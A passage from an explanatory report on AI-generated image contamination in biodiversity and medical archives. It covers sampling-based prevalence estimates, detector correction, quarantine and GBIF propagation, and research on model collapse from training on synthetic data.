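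## Measuring and correcting contamination in an existing collection

A curator who screens every new upload still has to deal with the pictures that arrived before screening began. There are usually too many to ask every contributor for an original file. Checking a random sample takes much less work and can show roughly how many of the pictures are synthetic.

### Estimating prevalence from a random sample

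If a share p of the collection is synthetic or carries undeclared generative edits, the chance that n randomly chosen pictures are all authentic is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.1%, a curator who checked 3,000 randomly chosen pictures perfectly would find nothing wrong only about 5% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A curator who does find nothing wrong in such a sample can say with 95% confidence that prevalence is below about 0.1%. For any sample of n pictures with no finds, the 95% upper limit on prevalence is approximately 3/n.

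If the check detects only a share s of the fakes, the limit rises to 3/(s·n). A check that detects half of them gives a limit of 0.2%, and one that detects a fifth gives 0.5%. Checking by eye may be weaker still, since the players in Pavão's game did little better than chance.

Even a perfect check of 3,000 images can only rule out widespread contamination, not confirm that a large archive is nearly clean. For iNaturalist's 610 million images, a limit of 0.1% still allows 610,000 synthetic ones. Users have marked about one image in 436,000 as synthetic, so a random sample would need about that many images to include one marked image on average.

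The curator can get more from the same work by concentrating on recent uploads. If half the archive predates convincing image generators and is almost certainly free of their output, all 3,000 checks can go to the newer half. If those checks find no synthetic images, the upper limit on contamination for the whole archive would be about 0.05%. Checking single pictures from many contributors is also better than checking a few people's complete albums, because someone who has used an AI tool on one picture has probably used it on others.

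A sample that contains only a few synthetic images gives an imprecise estimate of prevalence. Finding three in 3,000, for example, gives an estimated prevalence of 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.3%.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Software can check a much larger sample, but some of its flags will be wrong. If its sensitivity is s and its specificity is c, it flags a share s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p) of the pictures. The first part is the synthetic pictures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives

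prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 150 of 10,000 randomly chosen pictures, or 1.5%. In earlier tests, its sensitivity was 80% and its specificity was 99%. The formula gives an estimated synthetic share of 0.005/0.79, or about 0.6%, so roughly 100 of the 150 flags are false alarms. The next table keeps the flag rate and sensitivity the same and changes the specificity.

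| True specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9% |
| 99.5% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 0.6% |
| 98.5% | 0% |
| 98% | −0.6%, which is impossible |

An error of one percentage point in the specificity can triple the estimate or push it below zero. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the detector caught only 40% of fakes instead of 80%, the estimate would rise from 0.6% to 1.3%.

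The curator therefore needs a very precise estimate of specificity, which takes many authentic pictures. Testing 500 is enough to choose a threshold, but if the measured specificity is about 99%, the true figure could be almost a percentage point higher or lower. Getting within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 pictures. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test set for detectors, uses 600 AI images to measure sensitivity and 638 genuine photographs to measure false alarms. Even a detector that correctly passed all 638 could have a false-alarm rate of nearly 0.5%, by the 3/n rule. A sample of that size is large enough for comparing detectors but too small for measuring a prevalence of 0.1%.

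The authentic test pictures also have to come from the collection being audited. Shahriyar and colleagues' X-ray detector had 95% specificity on its home collection. An auditor who assumed the same specificity for the Indiana collection would have concluded that 61% of its authentic X-rays were synthetic.

A detector's sensitivity depends on the kinds of false picture in the collection. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) tested one detector on 100 fully generated images and 100 photographs that AI had partly edited, and the detector did worse on the edited photographs. Lees thinks edits are the more common problem in wildlife archives. If a detector caught 90% of generated pictures but only 20% of edits, and three-quarters of the false pictures were edits, its overall sensitivity would be about 38%. A curator who used 90% in the formula would estimate prevalence at less than half its true value.

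Having people check a sample of the software's decisions is often simpler. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a program that gathered 2,884 supposedly AI-generated images from fact-checkers' articles. The researchers labelled 300 by hand and found the program was right about 92% of the time, so roughly 230 of the full set were probably mislabelled. Some of the errors were real photographs that people had reused to depict a different event. The researchers looked only at images the program had selected, so they couldn't tell how many AI images it had missed.

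An audit should therefore sample both flagged and passed pictures. Suppose the curator obtains originals for all 150 flagged pictures and confirms that 40 are false. The curator then checks 500 of the 9,850 passed pictures against their originals and finds none false. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.6% of the passed pictures, or 59, could still be false. Prevalence in the sample is then between 0.4% and about 1%, and this range doesn't depend on an estimate of the detector's specificity. If 20 contributors had lost their originals, the curator should report those pictures as unresolved and raise the upper figure to 1.2%.

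### Why the overall share misleads

Suppose an archive the size of iNaturalist has 40 photographs of a rare owl, and four are fake. The fakes make up less than one in 100 million of the archive's images but 10% of its images of the owl. A random sample of 3,000 images would have about a one in 5,000 chance of including any picture of that owl, real or fake.

The set of AI-drawn bird stickers shows how false pictures could affect many rare species at once. If somebody cropped out the white borders and uploaded one sticker for each of some 11,000 species, the archive would grow by about 0.002%. The robin's record would hardly change, but a species with three real photographs would have four pictures, one of them false. The false one would probably also be among the worst drawings, since the developer had the least to work from for obscure birds.

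When a species has few pictures, checking all of them makes more sense than sampling. Checking 20 of the 40 owl photographs would still miss all four fakes about one time in 20, and checking the rest takes only 20 more checks. Alongside the overall prevalence, the curator could publish a list of the species with a false or unresolved picture. A researcher who studies owls will find that list more useful than the overall figure, which mostly reflects robins and mallards.

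### What to check first

The benefit of checking a picture depends on how likely it is to be false and how much damage it would do if it were. Most curators can only guess at the likelihood, but they can often judge the damage from how people use the picture.

Curators should first check pictures that are the only evidence for a claim. Removing a fake photograph of a mantis species from Malaysia takes the species off the country's list if it was the only photograph, but not if it was one of 500. Rarities and range extensions, such as the fake willow tit that Ryan describes, should come next for much the same reason.

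Pictures that illustrate species pages also deserve an early check, even for common species. People compare their own finds with these pictures, so one false field mark can lead to many wrong identifications. 404 Media's *Google serves AI generated images of mushrooms putting foragers at risk* reports that the top result of an image search for *Coprinus comatus*, the shaggy ink cap, was an AI-generated picture that looked nothing like the fungus. The moderator of a mushroom forum noticed the error, but a beginner deciding what to eat might not have.

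An ordinary picture can also become important later, as the pictures of feeding robins did in the diet study by Vendrow and colleagues. An archive can't predict every such use, but it can ask researchers for a list of the pictures they relied on and check those pictures before the paper appears.

Among equally important records, a museum should first check those whose pictures are most likely to be false. Recent uploads are more likely to be false, as are other pictures from anyone who has already submitted a false one. Pictures of groups that few experts study, such as mantises, also need attention, and a museum without a specialist may have to send them to one.

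The list of high-priority records can't be used to estimate how common false records are in the archive. If a curator checks 500 records from the list and finds 20 false ones, the 4% rate applies only to those 500. An estimate for the whole archive requires a separate random sample.

### What researchers have measured so far

Nobody seems to have published an estimate, based on a random sample, of how many images in a scientific archive are undeclared synthetic ones. Lees and colleagues found several hundred suspect pictures, but The Next Web doesn't report how many they examined, so their count doesn't give a rate.

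*We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) measured how much synthetic data people uploaded each year to Zenodo, a research repository, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. It counted bytes to compare different kinds of data, so a few large simulations could outweigh thousands of false photographs. The total also doesn't show what share of the synthetic data lacked a label. The paper concludes that determining exactly how much synthetic data there is in research remains "a complex challenge".

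The most striking figure for image search comes from PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren’t Happy* (2024), which describes a screenshot in which only four of 15 results for "baby peacock" were real. PetaPixel confirmed the problem by repeating the search and also getting several AI images. But the user presumably shared that search because the results were so bad, so the figure is weak evidence of how common AI images are across searches. A fairer test would search for a few hundred species chosen at random and check the same number of results for each.

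Some training datasets have a known share of synthetic images because their makers included them deliberately. About 13% of *MONET* (2026), an open collection of captioned images, is synthetic, and every image has a tag that shows its source. The synthetic images aren't contamination as long as they keep their tags. Most cleaning of wildlife image collections has had aims other than finding synthetic images. In *Bugs in Citizen-Science Data* (2025), Gavrilov, Schouten and Manolache describe an automatic filter they built to detect citizen-science photographs with poor composition, people or more than one species in the frame. A check for synthetic images could be added to a filter like this with little extra work, and would measure the share of images flagged as synthetic.

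Contamination has been measured better in text than in images, but the text figures can't be used to estimate contamination in images. A study summarised in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) ran a detector on 7,251 open-access medical articles and flagged 195, or 2.7%. Only six of those disclosed using AI to write.

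The 2.7% is a flag rate, so it needs the same correction as a count of flagged images. A detector with a specificity of 97.3% would flag that many articles even if people had written them all. The rise in the monthly rate since January 2022 is better evidence, because a constant rate of false alarms wouldn't produce one. The 2.7% is also an average across subjects that differ widely. The detector flagged 8.6% of articles on global health and none in several other fields.

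Biologists have already measured image duplication, an older problem than synthetic images. A 2016 study, summarised in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, found inappropriately duplicated images in about one biomedical paper in 25. Around half of those papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation. Duplication is much easier to count than synthetic images because an investigator can demonstrate it by putting two pictures side by side.

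### Quarantine, records and notice

When an audit finds a false picture, it is usually better to quarantine it than to delete it. Quarantine means removing the picture from public searches and downloads but keeping the file where staff can examine it. iNaturalist replaces a flagged image with a placeholder, showing visitors that an image was removed and why. If the flag was a mistake, the curator can restore the picture. Staff may also be able to use the file to find copies elsewhere and test new detectors. Deletion makes sense when keeping the file would cause harm, for example by exposing a patient's identity.

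The curator should keep an audit trail, a dated record of what changed and why. For the Brazilian blackbird, it might include the picture's identifier and hash, the name and location before the correction, the evidence that AI had altered the picture, and who made the decision. If software flagged the picture, the entry should also give the program's version and threshold. A researcher who used the record can then tell whether the bird was misidentified, the bird never existed, or the picture lacks an original file.

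If possible, the curator should tell the contributor about the problem before making a final decision. An audit often includes pictures uploaded before the collection had any rule on AI, so an accusation would be unfair. The contributor may be able to repair the record by supplying the original photograph. The curator can also politely ask whether the contributor used the same tool on other pictures, which could avoid a long search.

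### From iNaturalist to GBIF

A correction on iNaturalist can affect research well beyond the site. According to iNaturalist's *Thank you for helping generate most GBIF records for most species*, the site has supplied most of GBIF's records for most species since 2020. At the time of that post, 58.5 million of iNaturalist's 145.4 million observations were eligible for GBIF because they were Research Grade and had a suitable licence.

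If a user flags a generated image of a bird on iNaturalist and the observation becomes casual, the record drops out of the archive file that the site prepares for GBIF, according to iNaturalist's *If an observation’s ID or data quality grade changes, will that change*. Nobody has to send GBIF a separate correction. In *Observations of cultivated plants on GBIF*, a GBIF employee says that GBIF imports the full dataset every seven days. A record that is no longer in the file is "(presumably)" deleted from GBIF during the next import.

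If iNaturalist also makes its file once a week, the longest normal delay is about two weeks, one for the record to leave the file and another for GBIF to import the file. iNaturalist tells users to allow "a few weeks". In *Are IDs that change on iNaturalist updated on GBIF?*, one contributor gives one to two weeks. Another recalls a GBIF representative saying in 2019 that GBIF had no way to change names on records it already held. The employee's written account is better evidence than a remembered conversation, but a curator who has corrected an important record should still look it up on GBIF a month later.

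GBIF users may find it hard to spot false pictures themselves. iNaturalist lets observers license an observation and its photograph separately, so GBIF can receive the species, date and place without the picture. When a record disappears, users can't tell why from its absence alone. The picture may have been false, identifiers may have disagreed about the species, or the owner may have chosen a stricter licence.

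### Where old copies persist

GBIF's live database changes constantly, but many researchers work from saved copies. GBIF's *Occurrence snapshots* describes full monthly exports of the database. Each has a DOI, a permanent identifier that researchers can cite, and GBIF copies some of them to Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A false record that was live on the export date stays in that month's snapshot even if GBIF later deletes it from the database. This helps researchers reproduce old analyses, but someone starting a new one could easily pick up the deleted record.

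GBIF keeps the files that users request for less time. Blissett (2018), in *Change to GBIF download retention period*, announced that GBIF would delete new downloads after six months unless the user asked for longer. GBIF keeps files cited in papers for as long as possible, so the downloads behind published research are the most likely to remain available. It also keeps the search terms for every download. For example, one 114-gigabyte download from GBIF (2022) is no longer available, but anyone can run the same search on today's data.

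Other organisations keep copies that GBIF doesn't control:

- National portals list versions of iNaturalist's dataset with different cut-off dates. The one on a Taiwanese portal was 23 April 2024, and the one on a Swedish portal was 27 April 2026.
- Source Cooperative's *Derived data products from GBIF snapshots* (2024) offers GBIF records sorted into map hexagons. Its maintainers last updated the page in April 2025, and preparing the files can take more than 24 hours of computing.
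- Researchers deposit data with their papers. OBIS's *GBIF.txt* (2026) is a catalogue entry for one such file, which is stored on Zenodo.
- Users copy iNaturalist photographs to Wikimedia Commons by hand, according to *Contribution to GBIF*, so hiding the original on iNaturalist won't automatically remove the copy.

A researcher with an old copy can find most corrections by repeating the search and comparing record identifiers. Any record that has vanished or changed its name needs another look, starting with those at the edge of a range. For an important false record, the curator can also search for papers that used it and write to their authors.

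### Retracted papers and their figures

Images in retracted papers usually stay online. PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical papers, generally keeps a retracted paper and links it to the journal's retraction notice. Someone who has only a copy of a figure from the paper won't see that link.

Developers build image collections by extracting figures and captions from the archive's open-access papers. When a journal retracts one of these papers, the extracted image files don't change. The collection's maintainer has to learn of the retraction, find every figure from that paper and issue a new version. People who downloaded the old version then have to replace it.

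Late retractions make this harder. Someone who built a collection before the gout paper was retracted, or before a reader spotted the second "Tin Man" X-ray, could have included those figures in good faith. Filtering out retracted papers only when the collection was built would have missed them.

A figure collection should store each paper's identifier and compare it with current retraction lists before every release. Not every figure in a retracted paper is false, so the keeper can quarantine the figures and read the retraction notice before deciding which to remove. The keeper should also check for corrections, because a journal may replace a bad figure without retracting the paper, which leaves the old figure in the collection, credited to a paper that still appears sound.

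## What contamination does to models trained on it

If a false picture remains in a collection after an audit, a developer may download the collection and train a model on it. A single round of training can teach the model a wrong label or a false feature, such as the stripe that AI added beside a Grasshopper Sparrow's throat. If each new model is trained on pictures that earlier models made, rare features can disappear over several rounds. Researchers call this gradual loss of variety and accuracy model collapse.

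### Classifiers after one round of training

A classifier learns from pictures paired with names, so the damage depends on how well the two match. The altered picture of the oriole from Brazil matched the blackbird's name on its record, so a classifier trained only on pictures and names would have learned little that was wrong from it. If the photographer had kept the oriole's name, the classifier would have learned from the same picture that orioles can have red shoulders.

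In *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022) replaced part of ImageNet, a standard set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, with generated pictures. They made 1,400 pictures for each category with the image generator Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "A photo of African elephant". They then trained classifiers on the mixed set and tested them on real ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they replaced the same share of ImageNet with real photographs found by searching the web for the category names. The table shows how often one classifier, ResNet-50, identified the test photographs correctly.

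| Share of ImageNet replaced | Accuracy with generated pictures | Accuracy with other real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| 40% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| 80% | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| All | 15.7% | 61.3% |

Replacing 20% of the ImageNet photographs with generated pictures lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and replacing them with real photographs from the web lowered it by half as much. Even at 80%, the generated pictures lowered accuracy by 10.4 points and the web photographs by 7.4, so most of the loss probably came from having fewer ImageNet photographs. The two replacements gave sharply different results only when no ImageNet photographs were left.

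Ambiguous labels caused part of that failure. A titi is a South American monkey, but Titi is also a name for people, plants and places, and Stable Diffusion drew a mixture. The name "robin", which means different birds in Britain and North America, could cause the same problem. Other pictures showed false anatomy, such as an elephant with two trunks.

Hataya and colleagues think the main cause was a lack of variety. They estimated how much of the range of authentic test photographs each training set covered. ImageNet's training photographs covered about 79% of it and the generated pictures only 34%. More elaborate prompts, such as "a monochrome image of African elephant taken with iPhone", raised coverage to 45%, but a classifier trained entirely on the resulting pictures reached only 18.6% accuracy.

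In most archives, false pictures are added to real ones rather than replacing them. When the researchers kept all of ImageNet and added generated pictures equal to 20%, 40% or 80% of its size, accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 75.7%. Generated pictures helped when real ones were scarce. With only 5% of ImageNet, or about 60 photographs per category, accuracy was 44.7%. Replacing the missing photographs with generated pictures raised it to 52.1%, while using real photographs from the web raised it to 61.4%.

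A developer with few pictures of a rare species may therefore get a better score by adding synthetic ones. But people can recognise an elephant from its general shape, while telling two warblers apart may depend on a wing bar. The ImageNet scores don't show what happens when a generator gets the wing bar wrong.

Medical images also depend on fine detail. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained some classifiers on 5,000 real chest X-rays and others on 5,000 generated ones. They tested all of them on the same 500 real X-rays. Training on generated images lowered AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for both fractures and fluid around the lungs. In a second test, adding 4,000 generated X-rays to 1,000 real ones gave no consistent improvement.

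The size of these losses is uncertain, because 500 X-rays may include few fractures. Labeling errors may also account for part of the loss, because the generator made X-rays without diagnoses and software presumably supplied the labels.

Contamination can also reduce the variety of images a generator produces. When Hataya and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on ImageNet, its output covered 64% of the range of authentic photographs. Coverage fell to 59% when synthetic images replaced 40% of the training photographs, and to 49% when they replaced 80%. A common quality score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), did not reflect this loss. FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and a lower score means they are more alike. With 40% replaced, FID improved from 14.9 to 11.0, so a developer who checked only that score would have concluded that contamination had made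 the generator better.

### How variety disappears over repeated rounds

Model collapse can be explained with numbers instead of images. Suppose the bill lengths of a bird species follow a bell curve, and a simple model stores only the curve's average and its variance, a measure of spread. The model generates 100 bill lengths. A second model fits a new curve to those 100 and generates 100 more to train a third model.

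The maximum-likelihood method estimates variance by averaging the squared distances from the sample's own mean. The sample is always a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is on average 1% too low. After k rounds with n samples each,

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵏ × original variance

With 100 samples a round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37%. A typical run ends with only about 13%; the average is higher because a few runs stay wide.

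Correcting the 1% error doesn't prevent collapse. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove that the curve still narrows to a single point when they divide by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. The process is slow, though, because the number of rounds it takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples in each round. A model that generated a million bill lengths each time would need something like a million rounds.

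Rare types can disappear much sooner. If a type makes up 0.1% of images, a random sample of 1,000 contains none of them with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The next model never sees the type and can't generate it, so it doesn't return. Suresh and colleagues give a formula for repeated rounds. If a large collection starts with λ images of a rare type, the chance that the type has gone after k rounds is approximately

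e^(−λ·gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − e^(−gₖ)

| Images of the type at the start | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 10 rounds | Gone after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Practically never | Practically never | 14% |

A species with 100 pictures is safe for many rounds, while one with a single picture has probably gone after two.

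The formula assumes that each model reproduces its sample as accurately as possible, so chance is the only source of error. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes two other sources of error in neural networks. A network may be unable to represent the full variety of its training images, and training may fail to find the best version of the network. A generator that already favours common features would probably lose rare ones faster than the table suggests.

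### The first experiments with training loops

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought this problem to wide attention with a paper in Nature, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. A 2023 version introduced the term "model collapse". The researchers mainly studied sequences in which each model was trained only on the output of the one before, using bell curves, a simple kind of image generator and language models. They found that rare content disappeared first, and concluded that indiscriminate training on generated material causes "irreversible defects".

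Also in 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues compared three training loops for image generators. In the fully synthetic loop, each model was trained only on generated images. The augmentation loop added generated images to a fixed set of real ones, while the fresh-data loop added new real images every round. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the fresh-data loop avoided a decline.

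iNaturalist is most like the fresh-data loop, because people upload new photographs every day and most of them are presumably authentic. A museum that has finished photographing its historical specimens is closer to the augmentation loop. Its real images stay fixed, while the supply of generated pictures on the web keeps growing.

### Chest X-rays over four rounds

He and colleagues studied such loops in medicine, analysing more than 800,000 synthetic items from separate experiments on X-ray images, X-ray reports and other clinical text. The paper's summary combines the results, but the most alarming figure doesn't come from generated images.

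The image experiment began with 5,534 authentic chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. A diffusion model learned from these and generated 5,534 new ones. Each later model learned only from the images generated by the model before it. The FID rose from 22.9 for the first generated set to 51.3, 78.8 and then 115.9, as the X-rays lost contrast and anatomical detail.

Common conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, stayed about as frequent as before. Pneumonia and consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, became much rarer. The share of male patients rose from 53% to 70%, and ages clustered around 60.

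A separate program identified the diseases in the generated X-rays. It was trained on authentic images, so it may have missed some signs of pneumonia in the later images because their quality was so poor. Even if it did, those images would be bad examples of pneumonia for the next model.

In the second experiment, a program wrote reports on 9,781 real X-rays. The X-rays stayed the same in every round, but each new version of the program learned from reports the previous version had written. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when the patient had a serious condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

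The 40% therefore reflects the effect of having software label authentic images. An archive could face a similar problem if it kept every photograph but had a program caption them, then trained the next program on those captions.

The paper's summary lists pneumothorax (air leaking into the space around the lung) among the findings that vanish, but the evidence is contradictory. In one analysis, the share of real cases that the reports mentioned fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of all X-rays with a reported pneumothorax rose from 34.2% to 95.2%, even though 95.2% of the reports also counted as normal.

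The counting method may explain the rise. To count the real cases the reports mentioned, the researchers searched for the name of each condition and checked the 30 characters before it for a negation. Such a search would miss the "No" in "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax". If they used it in both analyses, a program that kept repeating this sentence would appear to report a pneumothorax in nearly every patient.

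The text experiments used no images. A small language model trained on 216,307 radiology reports went from using 12,078 different words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. In a related test, two doctors correcting 100 generated discharge summaries had to change 57% of the text from the first model and about 88% from the last two.

Keeping real data worked best of the remedies that He and colleagues tried. In the image experiment, the gap between the ages of the generated and real patients was 10.3 years with no real X-rays in later rounds, 10.5 with 25% real, 8.6 with 50% and 7.6 with 75%. Generating five times as many X-rays by the last round hardly helped, lowering the final FID in a smaller version of the experiment from about 192 to 172. Discarding the worst quarter of the generated X-rays helped more. With 25% real data, it improved image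 quality by 40%, to about the level reached with 50% real data and no filtering.

The text models benefited more from a small share of real data. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts authentic text, reached 211 after four fully synthetic rounds but only 8 when a quarter of the reports were real. Adding more synthetic text raised it to 347.

The fully synthetic loop is a severe test that hardly resembles current practice. A hospital doesn't delete its X-rays after each round of training, and a developer would normally notice that the images had become blurred. The dataset was also tiny compared with a corpus such as BioCLIP 2's 214 million images. He and colleagues acknowledge that they sped up the process and that real contamination may be more gradual. The versions with 50% or 75% real data are closer to practice, but they still contain far more synthetic material than anyone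 has found in a scientific archive.

### Does keeping the real data prevent collapse?

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier work overstated the danger by discarding old data each round. The paper proves this for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d measurements. The first model learns from T real examples. The next learns from the first model's predictions for the same measurements, with random noise of variance σ² added.

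If each model learns only from the latest answers, the error after n rounds is E × n, where E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the error of the first model. If the developers keep everything, including the real examples, it is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The total squared error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its new noise changes the weights by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much to the squared error.

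Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a developer who discards the real data but generates enough new answers to match the size of the growing dataset. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Round | Latest synthetic batch only | Only synthetic data, in growing amounts | Real data kept, synthetic data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
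| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The extra volume helps, but the error still grows without limit if the real examples are missing. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result for accumulated data to a wider family of statistical models.

Tests on neural networks mostly agreed, but the result for images was weaker. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of face generators, starting with about 200,000 photographs. When they kept all the data, the error still rose, but much more slowly than when each new set replaced the last. The faces still varied in sex, for example, but the generators no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories. Someone training a model on bird plumage would worry about losing small details like these, which only some individuals have.

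In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach the apparently opposite conclusion that adding more data may stop improving a model when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic. They also study regression, but some of their examples follow a true rule and the rest follow a slightly different, false one.

Suppose that real photographs of a bird imply a wing length of 10 cm and generated ones imply 12. If 1% of the pictures are generated, the average settles at 10.02 cm however many pictures the developer adds. In a simple case with a very large dataset,

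extra error ≈ p² × mismatch

where p is the synthetic share and the mismatch is the squared difference between the two rules. With 1% synthetic data, the extra error is only a ten-thousandth of the mismatch, so "collapse" seems a strong word for it. For a species with one false picture among three, it is a ninth, which could matter a great deal.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied whether error keeps growing over many rounds of training, while Dohmatob and colleagues studied whether more data keeps reducing it within one round. Both results could hold for the same collection, because a model's error could stay below a limit and still never fall to zero.

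They also make different assumptions about the generator. In the accumulation proof, the synthetic answers are right on average, and their random errors are small if the first model had plenty of real examples. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic examples have a consistent error that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

Consistent error seems the more realistic assumption for scientific pictures. If a generator keeps giving hummingbirds a sparrow's legs, as the one behind the bird stickers did, adding more of its pictures won't average out the error. But the accumulation studies better reflect how people handle data, because archives and developers usually keep their old images. A large collection will therefore most likely end up with a small, lasting error, concentrated in the species with the highest share of false pictures.

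### What newer experiments add

Work from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on the images themselves. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) for the view that variance shrinks too slowly to matter much in practice, but argue that the quality and diversity of generated images fall much faster.

Shi and colleagues trained a series of diffusion models, the first on small photographs of animals and vehicles and each later one only on the previous model's output. Early models made new pictures, while later ones increasingly copied pictures from their training sets. Copying began in the first round when the series started with 1,024 photographs, but took several rounds when it started with 32,768. They found that the generated pictures formed ever tighter clusters, which gave the next model less to learn. Choosing a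 more varied subset of pictures for training slowed the decline.

Copying could cause problems in archives as well as in models. If a generator reproduced the same fake bird many times with slight differences, a check for exact duplicates would miss the copies, and researchers could mistake them for several independent sightings.

The subject of generated pictures affects how quickly they deteriorate. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) trained diffusion models on the models' own output. Handwritten digits stayed recognisable but became repetitive. Pictures based on a small part of ImageNet lost most of their recognisable objects within five rounds and turned into textures or blobs of colour. Wildlife photographs have more in common with ImageNet than with digits, so generated wildlife pictures would probably deteriorate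 quickly too if a model were repeatedly trained only on its own output.

Models trained on web data learn from one another's output as well as their own. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network in which arrows show which model learns from which. They prove, for regression and some broader statistical models, that error stays under control if reliable data reach every model, either directly or through other models. A model trained entirely on generated bird images could therefore remain stable if their generator kept learning from real photographs. It would still inherit any consistent mistake in those images, a case the proof leaves out by assuming that every model's method would find the right answer given enough real data.

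### Has contamination damaged a model in use?

None of these studies shows that contamination has damaged a scientific model that people use. The researchers added the synthetic data themselves, and none tested a species classifier.

Damage to a large model's overall accuracy would be hard to detect at the level of contamination found so far. If the 151 million citizen-science pictures in BioCLIP 2's corpus included AI images at the rate iNaturalist users have marked images for AI use, there would be about 350 of them. A hundred times as many would still be only 0.02% of those pictures, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points when generated pictures replaced 20% of ImageNet. Any harm today is much more likely to affect accuracy on species with only a few pictures.

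A developer could look for this harm by training two copies of a species classifier, adding a few altered photographs of selected rare species to one copy's training set. The developer would then test both copies on photographs whose history is certain, such as pictures of voucher specimens. If the contaminated copy did worse on the selected species, the developer would know roughly how many altered photographs it takes to cause harm.

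## Choosing images for a training corpus

Nobody yet knows how many false pictures of a rare species a classifier can tolerate, so developers have to choose training images without that figure. Two public corpora they can draw on are TreeOfLife-200M, the collection of organism images used to train the species classifier BioCLIP 2, and BIOMEDICA, which holds 24 million captioned figures from the open-access papers in PubMed Central. *A Large-Scale Vision-Language Dataset Derived from Open Scientific Literature* (Lozano, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes BIOMEDICA.

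### Using only older images

The simplest protection against synthetic images is a cut-off date. The public first got convincing image generators in 2022, so a picture that was in an archive by the end of 2021 almost certainly didn't come from one. It could still be false, like the 2020 photograph of the supposed Greek goblin shark.

The cut-off should apply to the date the archive received the file, not the date the picture was taken. The uploader supplies the date taken, so someone could generate an image of a bird today and date it 2015. Museum dates can also be misleading without any dishonesty, since the record for a plant collected in 1890 may carry that date even if the museum photographed it last month.

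The archive's date can also mislead if it belongs to the record instead of the file. Contributors to the Macaulay Library can replace an over-edited picture, which puts a new file in an old record. PubMed Central's guide *Accessing PMC Article Datasets Using Amazon Web Services* explains that an article keeps its version number when its content changes. The "last modified" date doesn't show whether an image was replaced, because it can change for unrelated reasons. The best evidence that an image predates the cut-off is a copy saved before then, or a hash of it from that time.

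The GBIF records in TreeOfLife-200M come from a snapshot of 1 May 2024, according to its dataset page, *TreeOfLife 200M*. That date is too late to exclude generated pictures, though it is before the release of Gemini 3, which Lees and colleagues used to turn a picture of an oriole into one of a blackbird. *BioTrove* (2024) describes a similar corpus drawn from iNaturalist's open dataset as it stood on 27 September 2024. The corpus includes only Research Grade images, but that grade doesn't show that a picture is real.

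A cut-off would still leave many thousands of photographs of robins taken before 2022, but it could leave very few of the mangrove finch, a critically endangered bird of the Galápagos. To test BioCLIP 2, its developers took up to 50 pictures of each species of Darwin's finch from TreeOfLife-200M, and they had only eight of the mangrove finch. An early cut-off would also exclude images from newer cameras and microscopes, and from places where people have only recently started uploading, so the model might do badly on the pictures people give it now.

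The developer can limit this drawback by using different cut-off dates for different sources. TreeOfLife-200M includes about 52 million images of museum specimens. Museums usually photograph their own specimens, so a later cut-off is reasonable for those images. For citizen-science pictures, the developer could apply the 2021 cut-off to common species and accept newer pictures of rare ones if an original file or a specimen supports them.

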